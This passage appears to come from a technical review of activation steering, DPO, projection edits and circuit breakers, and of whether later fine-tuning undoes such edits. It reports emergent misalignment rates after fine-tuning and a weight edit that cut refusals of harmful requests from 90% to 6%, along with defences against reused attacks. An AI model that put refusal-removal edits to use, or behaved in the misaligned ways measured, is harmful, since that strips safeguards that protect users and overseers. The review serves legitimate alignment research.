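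L = −log σ( sβ log[π_sv(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)] − sβ log[π_sv(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the frozen model, π_sv is the same model with sv added to its embeddings, and s is randomly +1 or −1. When s is +1, this is the DPO loss with the frozen model as the reference. When s is −1, the two answers swap roles, so the model is trained to favour the rejected answer when v is subtracted. For Llama-3.1-8B, training adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of 8 billion.

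The symmetry may be a weakness. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that BiPO fails when the intended change is drastic, since the opposite of an extreme behaviour need not be equally far away in the other direction. A single vector also has limited capacity. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found that, on a varied set of preferences about answer quality, the best fixed vector reduced a preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39 in Gemma-2-2B. The paper's own context-dependent method did better, which it attributes to the fixed vector having to work for every prompt. *YaPO* (2026) keeps a fixed vector but learns it in the space of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a few active features. This is meant to make the vector more stable and easier to interpret.

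The closer DPO itself comes to a fixed shift, h_DPO ≈ h_0 + αv, the less is lost by using one direction. Raina and colleagues argue that it comes very close. In Llama-2-7B, they found that a single direction dominated DPO's update in the upper layers, roughly 22 to 30. Subtracting the average shift from the tuned model's final embeddings almost restored the base model's behaviour. Adding a shift to the base model improved its alignment scores up to a moderate strength, after which the answers drifted from the prompt. These interventions show that a fixed shift can reproduce much of DPO's measured effect on the data tested, but not that DPO makes the same shift on every prompt.

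Jafari and colleagues provide evidence on when one direction is enough. Their method, MetaSteer, trains low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices with the ordinary DPO loss, using pairs that cover many different concepts. The trained weights are fixed, but their effect varies with the text because they change how strongly each token attends to the others. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift that MetaSteer produced with a mean-difference direction. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, and less for changes such as how to develop an argument. Explicit toxicity seems closer to the first group, which fits the success of projection edits on toxicity.

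MetaSteer also worked on concepts absent from its training data. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored out of 2, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score to 1.55, from 1.32 with prompting, the best reference method. On Gemma-2-9B the combined score rose from 1.24 to 1.52, but the instruction-following score fell from 1.80 to 1.58. General knowledge barely changed in any of the models. Jafari and colleagues warn that the adapters can weaken refusals in some contexts. Despite its name, MetaSteer is closer to ordinary preference tuning than to editing, and the comparison with prompting doesn't show how much it improves on standard DPO adapters for a single concept.

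A developer who wants a permanent edit could train a vector on preference pairs, then use Steer2Edit's closed-form formula to write it into the weights. Sun and colleagues computed their vectors from average activations, but their formula accepts a vector from any source. It needs one for each block it edits, whereas BiPO normally trains a vector for one layer.

### A shared trade-off between preference and usefulness

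Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and steering as versions of one operation. If a layer computes Wh + b, where b is a constant bias, all three change it to

(W + m_1 ΔW)h + (b + m_2 Δb)

The multipliers m_1 and m_2 set the strength of each change. Steering changes only the bias, adapters change only the weight matrix, and fine-tuning can change both. A projection edit also fits this form, with ΔW = −PW. Setting m_1 to 0.5 removes half of the unwanted component, 1 removes all of it, and 2 reverses its sign. Many recent models, including Llama, have no bias in these layers, so a developer would have to add one to make a steering vector permanent.

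To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues use pairs of answers, one that shows a chosen concept and one that doesn't. They measure preference as the log-odds of the answer with the concept against the one without it, and usefulness as the log-odds that the model produces either answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.03 to the answer with the concept and 0.01 to the other, preference is log 3, or 1.10, and usefulness is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. If a stronger intervention changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.20 and usefulness falls to −4.60.

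Xu and colleagues tested all three kinds of change on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Qwen2.5-7B, training each with both a supervised and a preference-based loss. The curves had similar shapes. Preference rose roughly in proportion to the multiplier while it was small, then levelled off. Usefulness was highest near zero and fell as the change grew in either direction. They suggest that normal embeddings occupy a limited region, and that a large shift moves them outside it, where the later layers can't decode them.

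The explanation is plausible, but the measure of usefulness counts any other answer as a failure, even an equally good one in different words. The results also don't cover projection edits or edits applied to a tuned model. They are still a reason for caution when combining methods, because two changes that are each mild enough alone could together push the embeddings too far. Lowering both multipliers and testing several pairs of values would be safer than applying each method at the strength that worked best on its own.

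*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows how combining fine-tuning with steering can do more than either alone. A transformer block adds its output F(x) to its input x. As a simplified example, suppose both are ordinary numbers and the goal is 2x + 3F(x). Fine-tuning that only rescales F can produce x + 3F(x), but it can't change the first term. A steering step that rescales the sum can produce 2x + 2F(x), but it changes both terms equally. Rescaling F by 1.5 and then the sum by 2 gives the intended result. In the paper's tests on real datasets, training both together surpassed the best results of either alone. The steering in this example depends on the input, so the argument does not carry over directly to a constant vector or a projection edit.

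### Training on internal representations

Circuit breakers set a training target for the model's embeddings rather than its output. The training data consist of harmful answers and ordinary text, with a separate loss term for each. On harmful answers, the loss penalises the cosine similarity between the new model's embeddings and the original model's, until the two are perpendicular. On ordinary text, it penalises the distance between the two models' embeddings. If the original embedding of a harmful answer is (1, 0), a new embedding of (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.6, and (0, 1) has none.

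The first part resembles an edit because it disrupts a representation without specifying what the model should write instead. But the developer doesn't choose a direction to remove, because gradient descent determines how the weights change, usually through low-rank adapters. The method also doesn't need preference pairs, since the harmful answers and the ordinary text can be unrelated.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers protected the same released chat models against reused attacks about as well as EVA did, but usually reduced general ability more. The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on answering questions about a passage fell from 77.0 to 48.9, compared with 75.2 after EVA. Its other task scores fell far less, so the problem may be specific to that task or its answer format. As with EVA, Wang and colleagues did not test circuit breakers on the base model without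 the earlier tuning.

Keeping a model's embeddings close to the original is not enough to keep it safe. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty called LDIFS, which resembles the second part of the circuit-breaker loss but applies to the fine-tuning data. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. After the medical training, 20.2% of general answers were misaligned with the penalty and 19.8% without it. Penalising changes in the output probabilities instead reduced the figure to 1.6%, but it also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. Accuracy on that task stayed at zero, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning.

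### When later tuning undoes the effect of an edit

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to give shorter answers, then trained all the weights using either RLHF or supervised examples. The edit replaces each matrix W with W + a uuᵀW, where u is a direction for brevity and a sets the strength. This strengthens what the matrix already writes along u, whereas a projection would remove it.

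The table gives the average length of answers to requests for a brief summary.

| Version | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | 107.8 |
| RLHF only | 95.9 |
| Edit only | 60.7 |
| Edit, then RLHF | 59.4 |
| Edit, then supervised training | 68.6 |

Answers from all five edited models stayed short after RLHF, and the comparison with RLHF alone shows that the training did not produce the brevity by itself. The lengths don't show whether RLHF improved the answers as much as it would have without the edit. Results were less consistent with supervised training. SOLAR-10.7B's answers grew from 72 tokens after the edit to 128 after training, slightly longer than the original 127, while Llama-3.1-8B's became even shorter. Glass and colleagues did not report the length after supervised training alone, so some of the brevity in the Llama models may come from the training data.

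Another edit suppressed refusals, which is useful here only as an example of removing a trained behaviour. The models refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit, 6% after it, and 61% after subsequent supervised training on general instructions. Only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals, and the same training hardly changed the unedited models, which refused 94% afterwards. When RLHF followed the edit instead, the models refused 7%. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better in general.

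The behaviour came back even though the edit was still in the weights. None of the 20 training runs reversed more than 0.79% of the weight change. Training did alter the matrices along the edited direction, but this change was almost perpendicular to the one that would have undone the edit. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

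A toxicity edit could fail in the same way. After further training, PW might still be close to zero even though the model has learned to write insults using other directions or the attention blocks. Checking the weights wouldn't reveal this, so the developer has to repeat the output tests. Applying the same projection again probably wouldn't help. Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction would no longer control the recovered behaviour, though they did not test this. Computing new directions from the tuned model would be better.

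Three of the combinations in this section have been compared with each of their parts alone: the brevity edit followed by RLHF, the refusal edit followed by supervised training, and the joint training in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. The combination of DPO and projection edits still needs this comparison. A suitable test would start from one base model and one set of preference pairs, and compare five versions: the original, DPO alone, the edit alone, DPO followed by the edit, and the edit followed by DPO. Measuring toxicity, perplexity and refusals before and after a small amount of harmless fine-tuning would show which order gives the better model and which order's effects last longer.
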